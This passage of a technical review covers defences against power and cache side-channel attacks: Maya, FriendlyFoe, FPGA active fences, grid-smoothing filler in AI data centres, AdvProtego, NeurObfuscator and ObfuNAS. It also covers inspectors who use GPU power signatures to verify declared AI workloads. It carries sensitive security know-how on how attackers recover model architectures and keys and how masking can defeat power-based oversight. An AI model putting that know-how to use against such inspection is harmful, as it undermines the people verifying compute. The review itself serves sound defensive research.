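| One of 4 videos during encoding | 25% | 72% | 90% | 24% |
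| One of 7 web pages | 14% | 51% | 40% | 10% |

The constant target did worse than random changes on the videos because the leftover peaks stood out against a flat background. With the varying target, the attacker did little better than chance. The 14% in the first row may not be a leak, because a classifier trained only on the target values, which don't depend on the program, still scored 12%.

Averaging many traces defeats random noise but not Maya, because Maya leaves little of the original signal to recover. The average of many runs is mostly the average target, which is the same for every program. When the researchers averaged 1,000 traces of each program, the results were nearly identical. They also couldn't tell from a trace when a program had finished. Sampling every 2 ms instead of every 20 ms didn't help the attacker either, since the programs' phases last much longer than that.

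Maya was also the cheapest of the three defences. The last column multiplies average power by running time:

| Defence | Extra running time | Change in average power | Approximate energy compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 127% | −31% | 1.6 times |
| Constant target | 124% | −11% | 2.0 times |
| Varying target | 47% | −29% | 1.0 times |

The constant target was often lower than the power the program would have used, so the program ran slowly throughout. A varying target sometimes lets it run at high power. Still, a 47% increase in running time is a lot for a company whose main expense is its chips. Pothukuchi and colleagues suggest switching Maya on only for sensitive parts of a program or building it into firmware or hardware, but didn't test either.

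Another team tested Maya against a covert channel through a building's wiring. Four computers sent bits by changing their power use, and the receiver measured the voltage at a socket about 27 metres away. Maya stopped the transmission even though it acted only every 40 ms, longer than the 33 ms each bit took.

*FriendlyFoe* (Nam, Pothukuchi and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to choose the target, and reports 3.7 times less power leakage and 22.5% less energy overhead than a state-of-the-art scheme.

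### Faster signals and GPUs

Pothukuchi and colleagues designed Maya for attackers who look for patterns that last milliseconds or longer, such as those who read software power sensors or tap an electrical socket. It doesn't cover attackers with a probe close to the chip, who look for patterns that last microseconds or less. Defending against them would require a hardware controller that reacts in about 10 nanoseconds, which the researchers didn't build.

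The tests also used only CPUs. The attacks on GPU telemetry read power 7 to 50 times a second, which is slow enough in principle for a defence like Maya to counter. But the controller would need a faster sensor than the attacker's, because with the same telemetry it would always be at least one reading late.

Much of the variation in GPU power is also too fast for a 20-millisecond loop to follow. *Exploration of LLM Workload Reliability based on di/dt Effects and Voltage Droops* (Jiang, Garrigus and colleagues, 2026) reports measured changes of 50 to 150 W on an A100 running language models. In simulations of the same chip, power rose and fell about 4 million times a second during some matrix multiplications, and 29 million times a second in one case. At 4 million cycles per second, about 80,000 cycles pass between two of Maya's adjustments.

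Keeping the power steady also doesn't guarantee a steady voltage. The wiring that supplies a chip has frequencies at which it naturally oscillates. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, a 10-watt change repeating at 35 MHz lowered the voltage more than a 100-watt change repeating at 10 kHz. A defence that cancels most of the power signal could therefore leave a clear voltage signal if the remaining power changes repeat at one of these frequencies. To prevent errors, the researchers staggered the start of work within each kernel, which reduced the worst voltage drop by 20% without slowing the computation. Staggering changes the pattern, but they did not test whether it hides anything.

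### Active fences on FPGAs

On an FPGA, a defender can build circuits that react much faster than software. The usual building block is a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates with an odd number of inverters. Each trip round the loop flips the signal, so the loop never settles and keeps drawing power.

An active fence is a row of ring oscillators between the victim's circuit and the attacker's. *SHIELD* (2023), a paper on a later defence for shared FPGAs, credits the idea to a 2019 paper by Krautter and colleagues. The survey *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020) describes two ways to control the fence. A random-number generator can switch the oscillators on and off to produce random noise, or an on-chip power sensor can produce complementary noise by turning them down when the victim draws more power and up when it draws less.

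The fences increased the number of traces needed for a successful attack by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and those with a sensor worked better. If the fences worked only by shrinking the signal, a 100-fold increase would mean they cancelled 90% of it, and a 1,000-fold increase about 97%. Without a fence, many attacks on FPGAs need a few hundred traces, so with one they would need tens to hundreds of thousands. Collecting that many is slow for an attacker who has to share a chip with the victim, but an attacker who owns the device can often do it.

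The effect also depends on where the attacker measures. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* describes experiments in which the voltage dropped more in circuits closer to one that wasted power. A fence's effect should also vary with distance, so a fence tuned to cancel the victim's signal at one sensor may cancel too much or too little of it elsewhere on the chip.

Much of this work aims to protect ciphers rather than neural networks. *Programmable Ring Oscillator (PRO)* (2021) reports that randomly switching an oscillator's frequency significantly reduced a cipher's leakage on a Spartan-6 FPGA. The same oscillators can detect attempts to induce faults, because their frequency changes when the supply voltage is disturbed. *Backing the Wrong Horse* (2025) argues that existing methods of this kind don't protect well enough against correlation power analysis. Its method adds small circuits to individual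 bits to break the link between their values and the power drawn.

A neural-network accelerator can take up much of an FPGA and draw far more power than a cipher, which is a small, fixed target. A fence for an accelerator would therefore have to be correspondingly large.

### Filler work in AI data centres

Operators of large training clusters already run dummy work on their GPUs to protect the electricity grid. During the training of a large model, thousands of GPUs alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, explain that a GPU can draw close to its maximum power while calculating and close to its idle power while exchanging results. Across a cluster, these swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

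In one measured training job, most of the variation in power consumption repeated between 0.2 and 3 times a second. Long transmission lines and power-station turbines have natural frequencies, and regular power swings at those frequencies can damage equipment. Electricity companies therefore limit how quickly and how much a data centre's consumption may change.

Choukse and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describe Firefly, a program that fills gaps in a training job's GPU activity with matrix multiplications. It shares the GPU with the training job through Multi-Process Service (MPS) and reads the GPU's activity counters every millisecond. When activity falls below a threshold, Firefly starts multiplying. The counters don't show which program is active, so Firefly has to pause regularly to check whether the training job has resumed.

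Meta took a simpler approach on a cluster of 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Ardestani and colleagues considered starting the dummy work only when power dropped, but their power readings arrived too slowly, and the alternative required large changes to the training software. They decided to run it all the time. The dummy work keeps the GPU's matrix multipliers busy with numbers it generates on the spot, so it doesn't use the L2 cache or main memory, and it can draw almost 800 W per GPU.

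Meta's program also times its own instructions. If they take longer than expected, which suggests that the training job needs the same compute unit, the program stops using that unit. Attackers measure the same contention for hardware to spy on neighbouring jobs.

The GB200 can also do this in hardware. The operator sets a minimum power level, or floor, and the GPU burns extra power whenever the workload would draw less. Other settings limit how fast power may rise or fall and how long the GPU stays at the floor after the work stops. Because the hardware controls the power, it reacts quickly and needs no dummy program.

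The other method is to store energy. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies for the GB300, the GB200's successor, with capacitors that hold 65 joules per GPU. The job in the earlier example would need only 7.2 joules to smooth each cycle. But 65 joules can cover a 300 W shortfall for about a fifth of a second, so longer pauses still require a floor or a battery.

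In *EasyRider* (2026), Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues at Stanford built a 10-kilowatt prototype that uses energy storage in the rack to smooth power without wasting energy or requiring changes to the training software. They put the cost of parts for a 10-kilowatt unit at $3,500 in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026).

| Method | Reported cost | Reported effect | Where swings can remain |
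|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly | Under 5% slowdown; several processor cores; extra energy | Can raise power to the GPU's full rating | While Firefly reacts or pauses |
| Meta's constant filler | Under 3% slowdown; extra energy | Removed the training pulses on a large cluster | Wherever the filler backs off late |
| GB200 power floor | 10.5% more energy with a 90% floor, in simulation | Keeps power above the floor | Between the floor and the peak |
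| GB300 capacitors | About half the volume of the power supply | 30% lower peak demand on the grid | Inside the rack |

### Would grid smoothing hide a workload?

These systems resemble complementary noise and show that filling in the gaps is practical on a very large scale. But their designers measured how well the systems protect the grid. The grid responds to the combined power draw of thousands of GPUs over tenths of a second or longer, whereas an attacker may be interested in one GPU and can average away whatever noise is left.

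Choukse and colleagues explain that the GB200's power floor can be no higher than 90% of the GPU's rated power, while short peaks can reach at least 110%. That leaves a range of 20%, or 240 W on a 1,200-watt GPU. If a secret moved the power across that whole range and the background noise was 100 W, an attacker would guess wrong 12% of the time with one trace and 0.8% with four. An electricity company that allows swings of that size might still accept the same setting.

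The floor could work much better for a lighter job. If the hardware reacts fast enough, a 600 W floor would completely hide a job that never draws more than 600 W, using the 43% extra energy calculated earlier. The setting that keeps the GPU at the floor after work stops would hide short breaks, but not the end of a job, because an attacker who knows the delay can subtract it.

Capacitors in the power supply do not hide a GPU's power swings from a co-tenant. NVIDIA says that its design tolerates swings inside the rack, where the GPU's power sensor is. The capacitors could help against someone who taps the building's power lines.

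Filler work hides only the signals it affects. Meta's program avoids the cache and main memory so as not to slow training, and therefore adds almost no contention there. A neighbour timing its own memory accesses would probably see the training job as clearly as before. Hiding memory traffic would require dummy traffic, which would slow the job.

The obvious way to test each smoothing method would be to repeat an attack such as *Energon* with the method on and off, and to let the attacker train on the smoothed traces. Smoothing may not be enough, because with a constant power target on CPUs, an attacker could still identify the program 62% of the time from power that looked almost flat.

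### Inspectors use the same signal

Some researchers want to use power measurements to check what AI developers are doing. Under an international agreement on AI, a data centre's operator might declare that it uses its chips only to answer queries, and an inspector would need to confirm that it isn't also using them to train a model. The inspector could measure power with a current probe outside the chip, which doesn't depend on the operator's software.

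Training produces large steps in power draw every few seconds, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), but answering queries doesn't produce similar patterns. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, researchers clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 GPU and recorded 25 other programs as well as 17 models, each answering queries and going through three kinds of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 97% accuracy on families of models it hadn't seen before.

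Kimpson tried a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The inspector first records the GPU doing only what the operator has declared, in this case answering queries and sitting idle. A program learns what those recordings look like and flags anything different. It examines the current in five-second windows, using 25 measurements of the signal's rhythm and frequencies, none of which depends on its overall strength. To avoid false alarms, the program raises an alarm only when three out of five successive windows look abnormal.

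The study used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. When run as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The episodes lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

An alarm means only that the GPU is doing something the operator didn't declare. Ordinary scientific calculations also set it off, so an inspector would have to investigate before accusing anyone. The study covered only one GPU and one small model, and it relied on trustworthy reference recordings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power measurements alone constrain the amount of hidden computation only weakly.

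Masking conflicts with this use of power measurements, because a defence that makes every workload look the same to a spy also makes them look the same to an inspector. Smoothing power draw for the grid may already have some of this effect. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the readings of a power meter for a whole data centre and finds that training produces a regular rhythm, which is absent when the data centre only answers queries. Electricity companies want operators to remove this kind of swing.

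Parties to an agreement could avoid part of the conflict by choosing where to measure. If an operator smooths its power with capacitors or batteries, an inspector's probe between the storage and the GPU would still record the full signal, but very little of it would reach the grid or anyone tapping the building's power lines. This doesn't work for filler that runs on the GPU. The parties would have to agree on how much filler is allowed, and the operator would have to declare what it uses.

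Measuring more slowly could also help. Kimpson's equipment took about 200,000 samples a second, roughly 50,000 times fewer than the fastest oscilloscopes researchers use to recover weights. In test recordings of training, 99.3% of the variation in the signal was below 20 kHz. An inspector could therefore accept a filter that removes everything above that frequency, which should protect the weights but keep most of the evidence of training. Even with the filter, the inspector could still learn roughly which models were running and how busy they were.

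## Noise computed to mislead the attacker's model

Most attackers use a neural network to interpret their traces. A defender can make that network misread a trace by adding activity called adversarial noise, just as adversarial images fool an image classifier. In early work on ciphers, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2020) report in *Adversarial Attack Based Countermeasures against Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks* that this noise defended cryptographic devices against attackers who used deep learning.

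### Why chosen noise can be small

Suppose an attacker's classifier multiplies each of 10,000 readings by either +1 or −1 and uses the sum to decide between two networks. If the defender changes every reading by one unit in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out and the sum moves by about $\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 100. If the defender knows the signs and changes each reading by one unit in the direction that lowers the sum, the sum falls by 10,000, which is 100 times the effect from noise of the same size. Hardware that can only add activity can still change about half the readings in the right direction, lowering the sum by about 5,000.

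Real attack models are more complicated, but the defender can calculate the best direction for each reading. The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_T\, L(f(T), M)\bigr)$$

Here $T$ is the trace, $f$ the attack model, $M$ the victim's true architecture and $L$ a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient $\nabla_T$ measures how each reading affects $L$, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change.

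The defender doesn't have the attacker's model, so it computes the noise with its own. This often works because classifiers trained for the same task tend to rely on similar patterns. But the advantage over random noise depends on how well the signs of the two models' gradients match, and an attacker can change the signs on its side by training a new classifier.

### How AdvProtego computes its noise

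*AdvProtego*, which Yan, Chang and colleagues presented at the hardware security conference HOST in 2026, uses adversarial noise to protect a neural network's architecture. It extends AIAShield, an FPGA defence that Yan, Chang and Zhang (2023) describe in *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks*. The defender needs no administrator rights and leaves the protected network unchanged.

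The defender prepares the noise in advance:

1. It records traces of many networks and trains a stand-in for the attacker's model, which turns a trace into a sequence of layers.
2. It computes one noise pattern for the network it wants to protect. Two runs of the same network never give identical traces, so noise that suits one trace may fail on the next. AdvProtego therefore starts with no noise and goes through many traces in turn. It adds the current noise to each trace, changes the result to mislead the stand-in and keeps the difference as the new noise.
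3. It applies a mask, which sets the noise to zero wherever the hardware cannot add activity.
4. It rounds the noise to levels that the hardware can produce.
5. It calibrates the commands by running each one, measuring the effect and adjusting until the measured noise is close enough to the planned noise.

When the protected network runs, a separate module issues the commands at the planned moments.

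The last three steps depend on the hardware. On an FPGA, the noise comes from 32 sets of 64 ring oscillators. The defender chooses how many sets to switch on and for how many of every ten sensor readings, giving 321 levels including off. Calibration matters here because the voltage briefly overshoots whenever the oscillators switch.

On a CPU, AdvProtego defends against Flush+Reload attacks on the matrix library by calling the library's functions at chosen times. The attacker can see only whether someone called a function, so each piece of noise consists of a function to call and a delay. On a GPU, the noise consists of dummy kernels that read or write a set amount of memory. Changing the duration of the victim's own kernels is difficult, so AdvProtego does not try to alter their timing.

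The defender can try to make the recovered architecture as different as possible from the real one, or try to make it perform badly. For the second goal, AdvProtego first runs an automated architecture search that rewards low accuracy, then computes noise that steers the stand-in towards the worst design found. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, that design had one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer, and its accuracy was 40%.

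### Results on three kinds of hardware

The layer error rate is the number of layers the attacker would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the recovered architecture into the real one, divided by the true number of layers. If a network has four layers and the attacker recovers those four plus six that don't exist, the rate is 6/4, or 150%. An attacker who reported no layers would score 100%, so a rate above 100% mainly means more invented layers.

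The table gives AdvProtego's results. The last column shows how much less accurate the stolen design was than the original after training, when the defender chose the second goal.

| Signal | Image collection | Layer error rate | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA power | Handwritten digits | 144% | 1.6 |
| FPGA power | CIFAR-10 | 128% | 17.4 |
| CPU cache | ImageNet | 137% | 9.9 |
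| CPU cache | Caltech256 | 115% | 16.1 |
| GPU memory | ImageNet | 157% | 10.3 |
| GPU memory | Caltech256 | 132% | 19.4 |

Four earlier noise defences had error rates of 49% to 95% on the FPGA, and the two also tested on the CPU and GPU had rates of 52% to 62% there. An earlier form of adversarial noise, designed for ciphers, had a rate of only 1.6% on the GPU.

Some of these comparisons favour AdvProtego. The tested version of Maya used Maya's varying pattern but produced it with AdvProtego's noise generator. The accuracy figures also appear to contain a sign error. *AdvProtego* reports that random noise and an active fence raised the accuracy of the attacker's CIFAR-10 models by 8.5 and 8.8 points, but Yan, Chang and Zhang's earlier paper gives the same numbers as losses, from 60.3% to 51.8% and 51.5%. If the earlier paper is right, AdvProtego's noise still reduced the attacker's accuracy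 about twice as much as these defences did.

The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time, using the GPU and ImageNet:

| Part removed | Layer error rate | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 157% | 10.3 |
| Combining many traces | 66% | 3.4 |
| Mask | 77% | 6.5 |
| Rounding and calibration | 17% | 1.5 |
| Search for the worst design | Not relevant | 0.8 |

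Without rounding and calibration, the noise barely worked. Adversarial noise depends on changing particular readings by particular amounts, so a defender has to deliver it much more precisely than random noise. That precision could be hard to achieve on a shared machine, where other programs can delay the dummy work.

The noise transferred to other attack models. On CIFAR-10, four models with different structures, including a transformer, recovered designs that were 10 to 15 points less accurate than the originals. The defence was weaker when the stand-in was less accurate. With a stand-in error rate of 38%, the error rate the defence caused on the GPU fell from 157% to 80%.

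### Rewriting the network instead

A defender can also change the network so that even an accurate trace gives the wrong architecture. *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) does this without changing the network's outputs. It can split a convolution into smaller ones and join the results, insert a layer that passes its input on unchanged, or add the output of a layer whose weights are all zero. It can also stop the software from merging small operations into one kernel. A search program tries combinations of these changes and keeps those that cause the most errors in a set of stand-in attack models within a time limit.

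On the image classifier ResNet-18, the tool produced a layer error rate of 244% and slowed the network by 2%. In a separate test on a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels, the attacker inferred 207 and 93. The 244% is higher than any of AdvProtego's rates, although the networks and attack models were different. Some of the errors counted in the 244% were correct readings, because the extra layers did run. An attacker who knew the tool's methods might recognise a split convolution and put it back together.

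A high error rate doesn't always hurt the attacker. *ObfuNAS* (Zhou, Ren and Xu, 2022) gives the example of a network with 77.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The disguise that looked most different from it could reach 93.0% after training, so the attacker would have ended up with a better model than the victim's. The paper's tool therefore searches for the disguise with the lowest accuracy after training.

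Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who recovers the disguised architecture perfectly and trains it as well as the victim could, so the protection doesn't depend on fooling a classifier. But the protection is small. In one set of CIFAR-10 networks, the stolen models were 0.7 to 2.6 points less accurate than the originals. In another set, they were 1.0 to 1.4 points less accurate, and the disguises added 20% to 50% more arithmetic. On ImageNet, the disguised designs were about as accurate as the originals. *AdvProtego* states that this method also lowers the victim's accuracy by about 1%, but Zhou and colleagues designed every change to preserve the victim's answers, and the loss they report is in the attacker's stolen models.

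Making the stolen design perform badly has another limit, which also applies to AdvProtego. An attacker who trains the design will notice the poor performance and can use a public design instead. The victim's design stays secret, but the attacker loses only the time spent training.

### Attackers who retrain

An attacker who expects a defence can train on traces recorded with it running, as the attackers did in the tests of Maya. *AdvProtego* doesn't report a test against an attacker trained this way.

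It does test some weaker countermeasures. On the FPGA, the attacker resized the traces, recorded them less precisely or used a model trained with ordinary random noise. None defeated the defence. On the GPU, the attacker tried three general-purpose filters, which reduced the error rate from 157% to 123%, 96% and 89%. Yan, Chang and colleagues call the improvement marginal, and a recovered architecture with an error rate of 89% is nearly worthless. However, the best filter removed over 40% of the errors without using any knowledge of the noise.

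AdvProtego's noise pattern is the same every time the protected network runs, so averaging 1,000 traces does not weaken it. But a classifier can learn a fixed pattern. An attacker who can run the defence on known networks can train a classifier on traces that include each network's noise, which may even make the networks easier to recognise. An attacker who discovers the pattern can also subtract it from the trace.

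The attacker may not have the defender's stand-in model, and a different stand-in would produce different noise. A defender could therefore keep its stand-in secret and replace it often. However, the attacker could train on noise computed from many stand-ins of its own. If noise transfers well between models, that training may also help the attacker against the defender's noise.

The pixel-changing defence that Etim and colleagues tested was vulnerable because it followed a fixed rule that an attacker could reconstruct. At the strongest setting, every type of classifier they tried became more accurate after retraining on the changed images. They conclude that a robust defence needs changes that are random or depend on the input. AdvProtego's pattern is also fixed for each network, though the rule Etim and colleagues tested wasn't adversarial noise.

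The attacker can also respond after the defender has added the noise. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) makes this point about people who alter their photos to confuse face-recognition software. Whoever trains the software can adapt to the alterations, or wait for a better model and use it on the old photos. An attacker who has recorded a trace can likewise adapt to the noise or wait for a better model, so the noise has to keep working for as long as the architecture is worth stealing.

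### Noise generated during the run

FriendlyFoe, which Nam and colleagues presented at the PACT conference in 2024, generates new noise while the victim runs. A small neural network looks at the most recent readings and chooses an average level $\mu$. The system then draws the target for the next reading at random from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\mu/2$:

$$y_t \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu, (\mu/2)^2\bigr), \qquad p_t = y_t - x_t$$

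Here $y_t$ is the target, $x_t$ is the measured signal and $p_t$ is the change the defence tries to make. Because the target is random, the attacker has no fixed pattern to subtract.

Nam and colleagues trained this network together with two attack models. These learned to identify the victim from the noisy signal, while the defence learned to push the attack models' answers towards chance with as little noise as possible. For the final test, the researchers froze the defence, trained seven types of classifier on traces recorded with it running, and reported the best result.

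One version replaced the pattern generator in Maya. On a real Intel machine, an attacker tried to identify which of ten programs was running from its power use:

| Defence | Strongest attacker | Energy compared with no defence | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 1.0 times | None |
| Maya | 24% | 1.9 times | 70% |
| FriendlyFoe | 17% | 1.7 times | 58% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The researchers estimate that an attacker would need about 30 runs to identify a program under Maya and 111 under FriendlyFoe. Maya's overhead was much higher in these tests than in its designers' tests, so overhead depends heavily on the setup.

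These tests also show how much a result can depend on the choice of attacker. The type of classifier that Maya's designers had used was 11% accurate against Maya, close to guessing, while a stronger one was twice as accurate. Similarly, a better classifier than the seven in the study might exceed 17% accuracy against FriendlyFoe.

The other version defends encryption keys against an attacker that times its own memory accesses. It delays the replies to those accesses and would have to be built into the memory controller. The researchers applied its noise to recorded traces and estimated the slowdown with a simulator. The slowdown was 8.1% with one ordinary program running and 2.7% with four. Padding every access to a constant time would have caused slowdowns of 11.1% and 7.4% for the same protection.

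The best attackers guessed each bit of an RSA key correctly 53.7% of the time and each bit of an EdDSA key 60.3% of the time. If the victim repeated the same operation and the attacker's errors were independent, a majority vote over about 1,000 runs for RSA, or 120 for EdDSA, would get each bit right 99% of the time. Random targets prevent the attacker from subtracting the noise, but averaging can still remove some of it.

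*AdvProtego* describes earlier adversarial defences, including FriendlyFoe, as tested only in simulation. That is true of the memory version but not of the power version. The bigger difference is in what the designers assume about the attacker:

| Defence | Secret | Attacker in the tests | Trained with the defence running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | Architecture | Has exact readings for every kernel | No |
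| ObfuNAS | Architecture | Recovers the disguised network perfectly | Not needed |
| AdvProtego | Architecture | Uses a neural network, sometimes with filters | None reported |
| FriendlyFoe | Encryption key or type of program | Uses the best of seven classifiers | Yes |

AdvProtego protected neural networks, which neither version of FriendlyFoe did. But its tests used a less realistic attacker than FriendlyFoe's, one who had not retrained their model.

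### From test boards to data-centre GPUs

AdvProtego's FPGA tests used random networks of 2 to 16 layers, which had only 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The accelerator ran at 10 MHz and the attacker's sensor at 150 MHz. Cloud FPGAs typically run at 100 MHz or more, so the noise generator would have to work at least ten times faster there to act as precisely.

Vivado, the chip maker's design software, estimated that the noise generator on the FPGA uses 0.001 watts, out of 1.737 watts for the whole design. That is about 0.06%, which seems too low for a circuit meant to disturb the supply voltage. Yan, Chang and Zhang report that an active fence raised power consumption by 50%. Measuring the power on the board would show whether the estimate is accurate.

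Measured inference time rose by 0.09% on the GPU and fell by 0.05% on the CPU, though the decrease is probably just variation between runs. *AdvProtego* also reports no increase in arithmetic, but this probably leaves out the dummy kernels' own work.

The researchers used profiling tools on a single consumer GPU, an RTX 4080, to record how much memory each kernel read and wrote, and they limited the noise to 1 kilobyte. The layer with 64 input and 128 output channels has about 295 kilobytes of weights if its filters are 3 × 3 and each weight takes four bytes. A 1-kilobyte change can affect a classifier that has exact counts, but a co-tenant who has to time its own memory accesses probably couldn't distinguish the change from ordinary variation.

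Larger noise would slow the model more. For a language model with 7 billion weights, noise equal to 5% of the model's own traffic would add 700 megabytes per token and slow the model by roughly 5%. On a time-sliced GPU, a separate noise program would have to take turns with the victim, so it couldn't add traffic while the victim was running.

AdvProtego computes its noise in advance and relies on every run looking much the same. Language models therefore pose another difficulty, because their traces change with prompt length and batch size. Yan, Chang and colleagues leave language models to future work, partly because most published attacks on architectures target image models. But attackers have since identified language models through memory barriers, power readings and a shared driver.

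The GPU version also leaves timing unmasked, so an attacker could ignore memory traffic and use only the duration of each kernel. Li and colleagues trained attack models on timing alone. Without a defence, the models' layer error rates were 8% to 13% for small networks and 18% to 30% for larger ones. The dummy kernels might confuse such an attacker if it couldn't tell them apart from the victim's, but *AdvProtego* doesn't report a test against an attacker that uses only timing.
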